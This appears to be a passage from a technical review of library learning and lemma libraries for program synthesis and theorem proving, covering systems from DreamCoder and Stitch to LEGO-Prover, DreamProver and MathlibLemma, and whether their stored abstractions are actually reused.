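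Current language models can write programs like these directly, so DreamCoder's scores are mostly of historical interest, but we can still learn about the objective from its libraries. Starting from a few primitives of 1959 Lisp, DreamCoder recovered most of the standard functions for processing lists. But the 20 tasks resembled exercises from introductory programming courses, which people write with those functions in mind. Some of the taste therefore came from whoever chose the tasks, as with FERMAT's list of textbook concepts.

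### Stitch's search for the best function

The expensive part of DreamCoder is the rewriting. For two short programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from each, there were about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, avoid this step with a tool called Stitch, which takes the programs as they are and looks for the single function with the highest utility:

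utility = length of the programs − length after rewriting them with the function − length of the function

Under the assumptions above, this is N(k − 1) − (k + a). In its experiments, Stitch assigned a weight of 100 to each token and 1 to each function call, so the match is close but not exact.

Stitch builds functions from the outside in. It starts with a hole that matches any expression, then fills the hole with a piece of code that may contain further holes. Filling a hole never increases the number of places where the pattern matches, so Stitch can calculate an upper bound on how much any completed version could save. Suppose the best function so far saves 6 tokens and the current pattern is log(?). If the pattern matches only log(x) and log(y) in the programs, at two tokens each, then even deleting both expressions would save only 4 tokens. Stitch therefore discards every function of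 that form without constructing any of them.

On the collections from DreamCoder's experiments, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and usually compressed the programs at least as well. The pruning was essential, and when Bowers and colleagues turned off all of Stitch's optimisations, it could not find even one function in any of eight larger collections within 90 minutes and 50 gigabytes of memory.

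Those eight collections each had 250 programs for drawing objects or building towers of blocks. Bowers and colleagues had Stitch learn up to ten functions from 80% of each collection and then measured how much the functions shortened the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. The functions also compressed the unseen programs, so they captured more than accidents of the training programs. For drawings of nuts and bolts, they shortened the training programs by a factor of 12.0 and the unseen ones by 11.6. The largest relative drop between training and unseen programs was for bridges, from 4.4 to 3.8.

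Stitch guarantees the best function at each round (apart from a rare exception that never changed the choice in preliminary tests), but not the best library, because the best first choice may not belong to the best set of ten. It also finds only functions shared by code that looks alike, so it misses some that DreamCoder's rewriting exposes. A prototype that added one round of that rewriting took under an hour to find all five of the standard list functions it was meant to find, while DreamCoder needed more than two and a half days.

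### Why even one function can be hard to choose

Stitch is fast on these programs, but no known method is fast on every possible collection. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues prove in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) that the problem is hard even in a very restricted form. In this form, each program is a row of n symbols, and there is one reference row. A *helper*, their term for a saved piece of code, is a choice of positions. A program matches the helper if it has the same symbols as the reference row at those positions, and the helper's value is the number of positions times the number of matching programs.

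Suppose the reference row is A A X and the programs are A A Y, A A Z and A B Y. Choosing the first position gives three matches and a value of 3. Choosing the first two positions gives two matches and a value of 4. Adding the third position leaves no matches. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose from n positions, so trying them all is practical for three positions but not for large n.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues show that deciding whether any helper reaches a given value is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed helper, but a method that found one efficiently in every case would prove that P = NP, which is a famous open question. Their proof translates a problem already known to be NP-complete. Given a list of which people belong to which clubs, choose some people and some clubs so that every chosen person belongs to every chosen club, and make the product of the two numbers as large as possible.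 Now let each person be a position and each club a program. Put the reference symbol wherever the person belongs to the club, and a symbol that appears nowhere else wherever they don't. The programs that match a choice of people are then exactly the clubs they all belong to, so finding the best helper would solve the problem about clubs. (The full proof also repeats each program several times, which multiplies every value by the same number.)

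This result concerns the worst case, so Stitch could still be fast on code that people actually write, and quick methods could still find a function that is nearly the best. In practice, the choice of programs to compress has probably been a bigger problem.

### When the collection is misleading

The saving formula uses N as a measure of usefulness, so anything that inflates N makes a function look more useful than it is. Suppose the pattern with k = 5 and a = 1 occurs in only one task. Storing it loses 2 tokens. If the collection contains three copies of that task, storing it saves 6 tokens, even though the function is no more useful. A system that chose its own practice tasks could raise its compression score by setting itself the same task repeatedly.

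One remedy is to delete the copies and count distinct tasks. DreamCoder and Stitch do part of this by dropping functions that are useful in only one task. However, when a collection isn't divided into tasks, Stitch treats every program as a separate task, so copies would still count as distinct tasks. Near-copies are harder to remove, because two slightly different programs may be pointless repetition or may share a recurring pattern that the library should capture.

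How a collection of programs was produced can also affect which functions a method finds in it. Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022), in *babble*, found that some programs for the nuts-and-bolts drawings scaled a shape by a factor of 1, which does nothing. They suspect that software had generated the drawings from a template for scaled polygons. In a sample of three programs, the redundant steps helped a method that compares only the text of the code, because they made every polygon look like a scaled polygon. The method found a function for scaled polygons and shrank the sample from 208 symbols to 72. Without the redundant steps, the sample started at 196 symbols, but the same method found only a function for unscaled polygons and shrank the sample only to 81.

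Their tool, babble, lets the user supply equations, such as "any figure is equal to itself scaled by 1" or "x + y = y + x". It stores all the equivalent versions of the programs in a compact form and looks for patterns they share, so it can put a redundant step back wherever that helps. With the equations, babble compressed the full nuts-and-bolts collection to 1,744 symbols, whether or not Cao and colleagues had removed the redundant steps first. Without them, it compressed the collection to 2,059 symbols with the redundant steps left in and 2,215 with those steps removed.

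Researchers have continued to combine library learning with rules for rewriting programs into equivalent ones. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) applies this combination to functions for mathematical software, and *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) applies it to chord progressions.

Equations can correct for different ways of writing the same program, but the tasks may still be unrepresentative. Testing on unseen programs, as Bowers and colleagues did, only partly solves this problem, because those programs came from the same source and shared its quirks. A stricter test would use tasks that someone else wrote for another purpose.

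### Short code that is hard to understand

Stitch gives its functions names like "fn_42", which count as one token each but don't describe what the functions do. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, found that uninformative names are a problem for language models as well as people. Their system, LILO, follows DreamCoder's loop but uses a language model to write many of the solutions and Stitch to choose the functions. A second language model then writes a name and a short description for each function, based on examples of its use. For example, Stitch extracted the pattern "a or e or i or o or u" from text-editing programs, and the model named it "vowel_regex". LILO could then define a consonant as anything that isn't a vowel.

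The table gives the average percentage of unseen tasks solved, over three runs.

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 76 | 89 | 32 |
| With unnamed Stitch functions | 53 | 86 | 21 |
| With named and described functions | 63 | 88 | 21 |
| Language model and systematic search, no library | 77 | 96 | 38 |
| Full LILO, with library, names and search | 77 | 97 | 49 |

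Adding the unnamed library made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. Adding names recovered some of the loss in two of them but didn't help with drawing, where several names or descriptions were vague or wrong. One description has the sides of a polygon doubling in length when they stay the same.

The full system did best, but on the first two kinds of task it beat the language model with systematic search and no library by less than one percentage point. The gain from the library was sizeable only on drawing tasks, where LILO's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points) that three runs are too few to confirm it. The evidence for the library is stronger without the language model. When Grand and colleagues gave each system's final library to a plain search program, LILO's led to more solved tasks on average than the libraries Stitch extracted from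 the no-library systems' solutions.

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, change the objective instead of adding names afterwards. They point to Perl golf, a game in which programmers write the shortest program they can and the results are famously incomprehensible. Their tool, Librarian, therefore measures length by how predictable the code is to a language model. It generates several rewritten versions of a group of programs and picks the one with the lowest

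−log p(library) − Σ log p(program | library)

from among those that pass at least as many tests as the original. Code that looks like what people write has a high probability, so it counts as short even if it has more characters.

On ten collections of solutions to programming contests, Librarian reduced this measure by 47% and the number of tokens by 34%. The rewritten programs also passed slightly more tests than the originals. But 38% of the functions in its libraries were used only once, and the token formula gives each of these a negative value, −1 − a, because N = 1. Perhaps a well-named function makes the surrounding code more predictable even when it is used once. These functions may also have been unhelpful, because Librarian compares complete rewritten versions and doesn't check whether each function is worth including.

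Predictability is also a proxy. A language model assigns higher probability to familiar names and structures, so this objective could penalize a good abstraction for being new.

### Compressing the past or preparing for the future

A library is meant to help with later tasks, but the formula measures what a function would have saved on earlier ones. Suppose the pattern with k = 5 and a = 1 again, has appeared only once. Storing it loses 2 tokens if it never recurs and saves 6 if it recurs twice more. The expected saving is positive whenever the chance of those two further uses is above one in four, so it can make sense to store a function that has saved nothing yet. Conversely, a function that saved a lot on tasks that will never recur only makes later searches broader.

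Hernandez Cano and colleagues call the usual approach *retrospective* compression. They propose that people instead use *prospective* compression, choosing the helpers with the highest expected saving over past and future tasks. To test this, they had people build black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from six basic shapes and seven operations, such as adding two patterns or reflecting one. Participants could save any intermediate pattern as a helper and use it in all later tasks.

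In the first experiment, most targets were transformations of earlier targets, so saving finished patterns worked well. In the second, the targets came in groups of four, and each target in a group combined the same hidden part with a basic shape in a different way. Saving finished patterns was of little use there, but someone who worked out the hidden part could prepare for the rest of the group.

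| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 14 | 16 |
| Patterns built correctly | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| New helpers per target | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Average steps taken by people | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Average steps without helpers | 8.6 | 9.6 |

The main text reports 30 participants in each experiment, but the appendix reports 26 and 25 after exclusions. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026) reports 34 recruits, 30 after exclusions, for an earlier study whose participants appear to be the same as those in Experiment 1.

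Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared these people with six models. Three of the models failed to finish at least one sequence. The other three were a retrospective compressor and two versions of the language model GPT-5.2, one with a record of earlier tasks and one without. In the first experiment, people's most frequently saved helpers compressed the full set of targets about as well as the retrospective compressor's helpers, and both were close to the best possible with hindsight. In the second, people's helpers were again close to the best possible and did better than those of all three of these models.

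This is decent evidence that people do something these models don't, but it is less clear that people are predicting future tasks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a prospective model, so nobody knows whether one would match people's choices. They also pooled the participants' helpers and took the most popular ones. This filters out individual mistakes, so a typical person's library may have been worse.

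The retrospective model may also have been weaker than it needed to be. It scored a helper by multiplying its size by the number of programs containing it, without subtracting the space needed to store it. A helper of size 20 that appears in one program therefore scores 20, and a helper of size 5 that appears in three scores 15. Subtracting the helper's own size, and 1 for each use of its name, changes the scores to −1 and 7. Some of the gap in the second experiment could therefore come from this omission rather than from looking backwards. Running Stitch's utility on the same targets would help to separate the two effects.

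Some recent systems try to directly select abstractions that will be useful later. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) describes a system that scores each abstraction partly on its potential to develop into more advanced ones. The system did substantially worse without that part of the score. Another approach is to test a function before keeping it. *Twitch* (Axelrod, Johansson and Smallbone, 2026) used Stitch to find recurring patterns in the proofs of an automatic prover for equations. In one problem, naming a pattern that means "not x" cut the proof time from about 250 seconds to 10. But adding more than a few such definitions slowed the prover, because each one gave it more steps to consider.

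Twitch therefore uses patterns only as hints about which steps to try first. When it learns from a group of related problems, it keeps a pattern only if the hint helps the prover re-prove the original theorem faster. It then compresses the patterns it kept and applies the result to harder problems in the same field. Twitch proved 12 problems with the highest difficulty rating in a standard collection, including those it proved using patterns from failed attempts.

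Tests like these need a fair comparison, since a system with a library often also makes more attempts at each problem. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) examined TroVE, a system in which a language model builds a toolbox of functions for solving mathematics problems, and concluded that its reported gains may have come largely from the extra attempts.

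## Lemma libraries for theorem provers and whether they are reused

The doubt about TroVE also applies to LEGO-Prover, which Haiming Wang and colleagues released in 2023 and which is the best-known attempt to have a language model build a library of lemmas. Two later studies re-examined it and found almost no sign that it reuses the lemmas it stores. There is better evidence of reuse in some systems from 2026, but not all of their gains come from it.

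### How LEGO-Prover builds its library

LEGO-Prover takes a problem and its proof in ordinary English and tries to write a formal proof that Isabelle accepts. It runs two kinds of process in parallel, and they share a database.

A *prover* process works on one problem at a time. It prompts the language model to rewrite the English proof step by step and to suggest lemmas that might help, stated in Isabelle but without proofs. It saves these suggestions in the database as requests. It then searches the library for relevant lemmas by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and prompts the model to write a complete formal proof with the lemmas it finds. If Isabelle rejects the proof, any lemmas in it that failed also become requests.

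An *evolver* process tries to prove the requested lemmas and adds the ones it proves to the library. It also "evolves" existing lemmas by asking the model to rewrite one to be more useful for a waiting problem or request.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on miniF2F, with 100 attempts at each problem. It proved 45.5% of the test problems, or 50% when people had written the English proofs. Their baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, proved 38.5%. It has no library, and uses the model to translate the English proof into Isabelle, then fills gaps with fixed rules. Wang and colleagues credited the improvement to the library, which had grown to more than 20,000 lemmas over all their runs, and wrote that its reusable skills let the system tackle "increasingly intricate mathematical problems".

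### Searching for a lemma in two proofs

If that explanation is right, some lemmas should appear in more than one proof. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for them in the logs that Wang and colleagues released, which cover the final, successful attempt at each solved problem. The prompts for those attempts contained 1,233 different lemmas. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none in three. A model might copy a lemma but change the spacing or a comment, so they also searched for the lemmas' names. Six names appeared in two solutions, and none in three.

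They then gave each problem its own database, so that LEGO-Prover could not share anything between problems. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. That is a weak test by itself, since a library has little chance to help with so few problems. In the problems that only the original solved, the supplied lemmas that might have mattered were very simple, such as a² ≥ 0.

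Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from the database of requests. It gives the model another chance at steps that failed, which would help even if no lemma were useful for a second problem.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also found little reuse in TroVE. Its final libraries held 15 functions, and only two were reused in correct solutions, a total of three times across 3,201 questions. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question, five of which must use the library. When the researchers replaced those five with ordinary attempts, the score on number theory questions rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

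Because the logs came from an old model and covered only part of what the system had done, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, ran LEGO-Prover themselves with newer models. Three runs over the whole test set with GPT-4o-mini produced 189 successful proofs, whose prompts had contained 583 different lemmas. Thirteen of the proofs included a supplied lemma word for word, so the model was able to copy one when it was useful. But no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. One lemma name appeared in two, but it belonged to a faulty step that the patching rules had replaced. In smaller tests with GPT-4o and o3-mini, no lemma or name appeared in two solutions.

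Wang and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that many lemmas can't be reused directly but are helpful as examples of how to formalise a problem. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how closely each lemma resembled the proof that followed it, with a modified edit distance:

distance = (words of the lemma that one must delete or replace to find it in the proof) ÷ (words in the lemma)

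Here a "word" is anything between two spaces. Adding words does not increase the distance, because a lemma is usually a small part of a proof. If 15 of a lemma's 20 words appear in the proof in the same order, the distance is 5/20 and the similarity is 75%.

Added text does not lower the similarity score, so a long proof can also match an unrelated lemma by chance through keywords that all Isabelle proofs share. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore compared the supplied lemmas with lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written for the same problems but never shown to the prover. At high levels of similarity, the supplied lemmas were more likely to resemble at least one solution, which suggests that the model borrowed from them. They were no more likely than the withheld lemmas to resemble two solutions, so a typical lemma seems to have helped only with the problem it was written for.

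Part of the failure came from the search for relevant lemmas. Some problems had no retrieved lemmas in common with any other problem, so they couldn't have shown reuse however good the lemmas were.

### Equal attempts and equal budgets

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used the price of model calls to estimate computation. They found that an attempt by LEGO-Prover cost about six times as much as one by Draft-Sketch-Prove with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. LEGO-Prover cost more because its prover calls the model in two stages and because they ran eight evolver processes alongside every three provers.

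The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Language model | Part of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover looks better if one counts attempts, as Wang and colleagues did, but its advantage disappears or reverses if one counts monetary cost. With GPT-4o-mini, it was worse on both measures.

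Seventeen attempts may be too few for a library to grow. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also ran the comparison the other way round, letting the baseline continue until it had spent about as much as LEGO-Prover's full run. The baseline stayed ahead of LEGO-Prover or within one standard deviation of it throughout, although they couldn't afford a full comparison for o3-mini. The figures for GPT-4o and o3-mini come from small samples, and the result for GPT-4o-mini is by far the most reliable.

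These results don't settle whether a lemma library can work, because the problems may have had little in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues had already suggested this explanation for TroVE. It is likely to hold for competition problems, because organisers try not to set the same problem twice and the standard facts are already in the proof assistant's own library.

### Smaller libraries and related problems

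*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the re-examination. Xujie Si, one of the re-examination's three authors, also worked on DreamProver. The system uses Lean and builds a separate library for each area of mathematics from about 100 practice theorems. Like DreamCoder, it alternates between two stages.

In the first stage, DreamProver tries to prove the practice theorems with its current library, which starts empty. If it can't prove a theorem directly, it breaks the theorem into smaller ones. In the second stage, a language model describes each theorem that came up, and the system groups theorems with similar descriptions. The model then proposes general lemmas for each group. DreamProver discards proposals that don't resemble anything in the group, that duplicate a stored lemma, or that it can't prove. When the library is full, it also removes its least-used lemmas.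 After five rounds the library has fewer than 100 lemmas, so DreamProver can put all of them in every prompt and avoid the search that limited LEGO-Prover.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the finished libraries on new theorems, using GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Theorems proved | Proved with a library lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
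| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

They call a lemma reused if it helps with any test theorem. The inequality library also easily meets the stricter definition, which requires two solutions, because 71 proofs drew on only 35 lemmas. In number theory, the number of uses exceeded the number of lemmas used by only eight, so at most eight lemmas can have appeared in more than one test proof. In combinatorics the limit is four. Most lemmas in those two areas were used once or not at all, although even one use on an unseen theorem is more than LEGO-Prover usually achieved.

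The inequality tests also suggest that the library helped. DreamProver proved 104 of the 154 theorems with its library and 55 without it. With a library built in a single pass, without later refinement, it proved 76. When Zhang and colleagues also removed the grouping step, the library became large and specific, and the total fell to 53. A version that searched a large library for each theorem, as LEGO-Prover does, proved 61.

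Zhang and colleagues report that DreamProver used 48% fewer output tokens on the test theorems than Hilbert, a strong system without a lasting library. That figure leaves out the tokens used to build the library. If building the library takes B tokens and using it saves s tokens per test theorem, the savings offset the building tokens after B/s theorems. From the reported token counts, this is about 90 theorems in number theory, 85 in combinatorics, and between 130 and 175 in inequalities, depending on which of two tables one uses. The test sets had 106, 43 and 154 theorems respectively, so the savings roughly offset the building tokens in number theory and inequalities, but not in combinatorics. Still, extra computation seems unlikely to explain the jump from 55 to 104, because building the inequality library added only about a third to the computation used on the test.

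The inequality lemmas that Zhang and colleagues print include Schur's inequality and Nesbitt's inequality, which every competitor learns. The number theory lemmas include the infinitude of the primes, which Mathlib already has. The language model had learned these theorems in training, and the practice problems determined which ones it wrote down. This selection is useful, but it is closer to compiling a good formula sheet than to inventing an abstraction. It would help to compare the library with a list the model wrote in one go from the instruction "list forty useful inequalities".

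A more direct way to test reuse is to write problems that are known to share lemmas. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does this to test a system that saves every part of a proof that Lean has accepted, even when the whole attempt fails. The system turns each saved part into a general lemma by replacing the particular objects with variables and listing the assumptions that the argument needed. For example, after proving that ab is positive for two particular positive numbers a and b, it stores the lemma that xy is positive whenever x and y are. If it later has to prove that (n + 1)m is positive, it can apply the lemma with x = n + 1 and y = m, and then only has to prove that n + 1 and m are positive.

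In the synthetic test, each later problem depended on lemmas from earlier ones. ProofEvolve solved 19.8% of the problems when its library could grow and 7.3% when Ye and colleagues emptied the library before each problem. Everything else stayed the same, so this is good evidence of reuse. But the test was designed so that old lemmas would be relevant, and the system still failed on about 80% of the problems with a growing library.

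The evidence from real competition problems is less clear. ProofEvolve solved an average of 57.8% of the problems in three collections, against 50.5% for its closest rival with the same model and a matched budget. On one collection of 60 problems, it solved 32 on average, but only 14 when it could not apply stored results. However, this experiment also stopped ProofEvolve from reusing results within the same problem, which mathematicians would hardly count as building a library, so it doesn't show how much reuse between problems helped.

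### Old proofs as worked examples

Another experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closer to the "soft" reuse that Wang and colleagues had in mind. They had a language model attempt 9,968 theorems from LeanWorkbook and kept its 5,546 successful proofs. For each of 744 other theorems, they searched this collection for the most similar theorems and put them in the prompt with their proofs. The model had one attempt at each theorem and couldn't call the retrieved theorems as lemmas, so it could only imitate their proofs.

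With eight relevant examples, the model proved 53.4% of the theorems, compared with 49.5% without examples. Eight random examples from the same collection gave 49.6%, so the benefit came from the examples' relevance. Copied answers are an unlikely explanation, because Ye and colleagues had asked five language models to look for test theorems that were near-copies of stored ones and had removed 256 of the original 1,000. They also found that 92% of the newly successful proofs did not reproduce any example word for word.

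The experiment doesn't compare equal amounts of computation, though, and this seems to matter. Over three runs, the model succeeded with the relevant examples in 351 cases where it had failed without them. The net gain was about 87 cases, so it must have failed with the examples in about 264 cases where it had succeeded without them. If most of this variation is luck, a second attempt without examples would raise the success rate by around 12 percentage points, three times the gain from the examples. Building the collection took about five hours on 128 GPUs, enough computation for roughly two more attempts at every test theorem. A collection could still be worth the computation if people used it for many thousands of theorems.

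### Ranking lemmas by the steps they save

The systems described so far rely on a language model to propose good lemmas. Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)*, instead generates many proofs from the axioms, without a goal to prove, and looks for parts that recur. He uses no language model, and his first ranking of the lemmas ignores what they mean.

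His proofs concern propositional logic, the logic of "not" and "implies", and use a single rule. From a proof of "x implies y" and a proof of x, the rule gives a proof of y. D(d, e) stands for the rule applied to the proofs d and e, and 1 stands for the axiom "x implies (y implies x)". One of his small examples is

D(D(1, 1), D(D(1, D(1, 1)), D(1, D(1, 1))))

which applies the rule seven times. If A is the lemma that D(1, 1) proves, and B is the lemma that D(1, A) proves, the rest of the proof becomes D(A, D(B, B)). The rule now appears four times, once each for A and B and twice in the last line.

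The *save-value* of a lemma is the number of steps that the collection would gain if one wrote out the lemma's proof everywhere it is needed:

save-value = (number of references − 1) × (steps in the lemma's own proof)

A has one step and two references, one in B and one in the last line, so its save-value is 1. B also has a save-value of 1. A lemma with ten steps and four references would have a save-value of 30. Save-value is a simpler form of the compression objective from library learning, because it treats references as adding no length. The whole proof in this example only establishes the axiom it started from, so a lemma can save steps in a proof that nobody needs.

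Wernhard tested the lemmas on 1,374 theorems of propositional logic from Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics. Plain enumeration of proofs had proved 554. It proved 143 more when he added the lemmas with the highest save-values as extra axioms, compared with 94 more when he ranked the lemmas mainly by formula size, shortest first.

He also gave the lemmas to existing provers, allowing an hour for each theorem. Vampire, one of the strongest, proved 1,290 theorems with a set of 100 lemmas, up from 1,023 without them. The much simpler leanCoP went from 90 to 609 with a larger set. Extra computation can't explain much of this, because generating the proofs behind Vampire's 100 lemmas took about 26 minutes, or roughly a second for each theorem in the test.

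Some lemmas directly gave the answer to a test theorem, but for Vampire this was true of only 62 theorems, so at least 205 of the newly proved ones must have needed further proof steps. If these proofs depended on the 100 lemmas, some lemmas must have been used in several proofs. This is an inference from the totals, and counting the lemmas in the finished proofs would give better evidence. Wernhard also chose these lemma sets from about 100 trial runs that he had scored on the same theorems, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should.

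Vampire proved fewer theorems as the number of lemmas rose from 100 to 12,000. It proved 1,290 with its best set of 100, 1,180 with 1,000, 1,091 with 4,000 and 1,064 with 12,000. The prover E proved 906 theorems with no lemmas, 893 with Vampire's best set and 999 with another set. Extra lemmas can slow a prover, as extra definitions did in the Twitch experiments, and provers differ in how well they ignore useless ones.

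Save-value did less well at predicting which lemmas people had recorded. Of the 64 lemmas with the highest save-values in one collection, half were in the Metamath test set. Ranking formulas from least to most deeply nested did better near the top of the list. Choosing lemmas for a prover may therefore need a different measure from predicting which lemmas people would write down.

### Lemmas that Mathlib lacks

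A lemma can also be worth adding because people keep needing it and the library doesn't have it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, call these small facts, which mathematicians use without comment, *folklore lemmas*. They mention that when Tao led a project to formalise a recent theorem in Lean, the interesting parts were comparatively easy and the "technical obvious steps" took the longest.

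Liu and colleagues' system showed GPT-5.1 the contents of 109 Mathlib files and prompted it for facts that seemed to be missing. The model proposed 9,148 statements, then rejected those it classified as false and repaired the Lean code of the rest. Liu and colleagues removed the statements that a standard Lean tactic could prove at once, which left 4,028. Several language models together proved 1,506 of these, and the whole process cost about $700.

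These filters test whether a statement is true, well formed and not completely trivial, but not whether anyone will need it. To test that, Liu and colleagues chose six proved lemmas from analysis, measure theory and probability, tidied the names and proofs by hand, and submitted them to the maintainers of Mathlib. The maintainers accepted three and rejected one because Mathlib already covered it. Liu and colleagues had not pursued the other two by the time they published.

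One of the accepted lemmas states that two random variables that are equal except with probability zero have the same central moments, such as the variance. The result is not deep, but without the lemma, anyone who needs this fact in Lean has to prove it themselves.

As well as being true, a new lemma in Mathlib should not repeat existing material, and its statement should be neither too special nor too general. It also needs a name consistent with those around it, the right file and a proof that others can maintain. Because these are judgements about how a lemma will fit into later work, acceptance is a better sign of its value than a proof alone. But six hand-picked lemmas are little evidence of the value of the other 1,500. Acceptance is also only a prediction that people will use a lemma, and Liu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their lemmas help a prover or a person with anything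 else.

### Testing for reuse

A count of reuse should start from finished proofs that a proof assistant has accepted. LEGO-Prover's prompts contained many lemmas, but the one name that appeared twice came from a step that was no longer in the final proof. A count alone would also be easy to inflate, because a lemma stating that a² ≥ 0 could appear in hundreds of inequality proofs even though a modern prover would lose almost nothing without it. The useful test is to delete a lemma, rerun the prover with the same budget, and see which theorems it no longer proves or now proves more slowly.

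The system without a library should also get as much compute as the other system used in total, including the compute used to build the library. This is a stricter test than giving both systems the same number of attempts. It can be too strict for a library that people will use for years, so researchers could also report the break-even point, where the library has saved as much compute as it took to build.

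The choice of test problems also matters. If a system shows no reuse on miniF2F, the cause could be either the system or the problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore suggest building test problems from a known library and hiding that library from the system, so that researchers can check whether the system finds the lemmas the problems share. ProofEvolve's synthetic problems come close to this. A fuller version would also include problems that share no lemmas. A growing library should not help with those, so any gain on them would have to come from something other than reuse.

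## Is valued mathematics the part that compresses?

A lemma library is worth building if it shortens enough later proofs. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that human mathematics, meaning the mathematics people discover and value, is the part of formal mathematics that nested definitions and lemmas can shorten enormously. Most other valid deductions would stay long whatever definitions one chose. If this is right, a program could look for valuable mathematics by measuring how well a region of formal mathematics compresses, without a list of approved concepts.

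### Why a few names can go a long way

The first example is the way we write numbers. With only a symbol for 1, the number 999 takes 999 symbols. If we add symbols for ten and a hundred, it takes 27: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones. With a symbol for a thousand as well, 27 symbols are enough for every number up to 1,998. In general, with symbols for the powers of b, s symbols are enough for every number up to b^(s/(b − 1)), give or take a constant factor. In base ten, nine more symbols let us write numbers ten times as large.

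Proofs are strings of symbols, and whether the same trick works for strings depends on how many different strings there are. Take strings of 1,000 letters, each of them a or b. If order doesn't matter, a string is a count of each letter, so there are only 1,001 possibilities. If we add four names, for ten a's, a hundred a's, ten b's and a hundred b's, we can write any of them in at most 28 symbols.

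If order matters, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. With M symbols available, including a and b, there are Mˢ expressions of length s, so covering all the strings needs roughly

Mˢ ≥ 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or s ≥ 1000 / log₂ M

With 1,022 names, M is 1,024 and s is at least 100, so some strings still need 100 symbols or more, however well the names are chosen. Getting every string down to 28 symbols would take more than 50 billion names.

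Aksenov and colleagues prove general versions of both results. When order doesn't matter, a set of names as sparse as the powers of ten makes the reach grow exponentially with s, but when order matters, the reach grows only in proportion to s, even if the number of names of each length grows polynomially. The difference comes from how fast the number of strings grows. Some systems in which order matters have enough rules for rearranging symbols to keep that growth polynomial, and they compress as well as systems in which order doesn't matter.

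The thesis is that formal mathematics as a whole grows exponentially, like the ordered strings, and that human mathematics is a thin part of it that grows polynomially. Aksenov and colleagues give an example of mathematics outside that part, theorems stating that some long, patternless logical formula is false however its variables are set to true or false. Such statements are easy to write down, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no system of definitions would give them all short proofs.

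### Unwrapping Mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues tested the thesis using Mathlib as a sample of human mathematics. They measured three properties of each of the roughly 464,000 items in a version from October 2025.

- *Wrapped length* is the number of tokens in the item as it appears in the library.
- *Unwrapped length* is the number of basic symbols that remain after replacing every reference with the thing it refers to, all the way down to notions built into Lean.
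- *Depth* is the length of the longest chain of references from the item down to those built-in notions.

If an item refers twice to something with an unwrapped length of 1,000 and three times to something with an unwrapped length of 10, its unwrapped length is 2,030.

The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, but the median wrapped length mostly stays between 50 and 120 tokens, from the shallowest items to those about 300 levels deep. The longest item, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Barkeshli and colleagues put its length in Mathlib at about 600 lines.

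Powers of ten behave in much the same way. Each is ten copies of the one before, so the definitions stay equally short while the numbers grow tenfold per level. In Mathlib, however, unwrapped length also grows with wrapped length, by about 0.4 bits per token, whereas the definitions of the powers of ten all have the same length. Ordinary numbers show this relationship, because larger ones usually take more symbols. Aksenov and colleagues therefore suggest that Mathlib is a mixture of items that resemble powers of ten and items that resemble ordinary numbers.

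### A fact about mathematics or about tidy libraries?

It is easy to invent worthless mathematics that gives similar measurements, which weakens them as evidence for the thesis. Let T₁ be "A and A", let T₂ be "T₁ and T₁", and so on. Every definition has three symbols, but the unwrapped length roughly doubles at each level and is over 10⁹⁰ after 300 levels. If A is true, then so are all the others, and none of them is worth stating.

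It is also hard to tell the two kinds of string apart with this test. Aksenov and colleagues reject the ordered model partly because its names would hardly ever build on each other. That is true if the names are scattered at random among the strings, but one can also choose names that nest. For example, let X₁ be ab, let X₂ be X₁aX₁, and let X₃ be X₂bX₂. Their lengths are 2, 5 and 11, and each later name again takes three symbols to define and roughly doubles the length. Such names would not shorten most strings, but the Mathlib test only measures items that already have names. The claim about polynomial growth concerns how many valuable statements there are of each length, which the test doesn't count.

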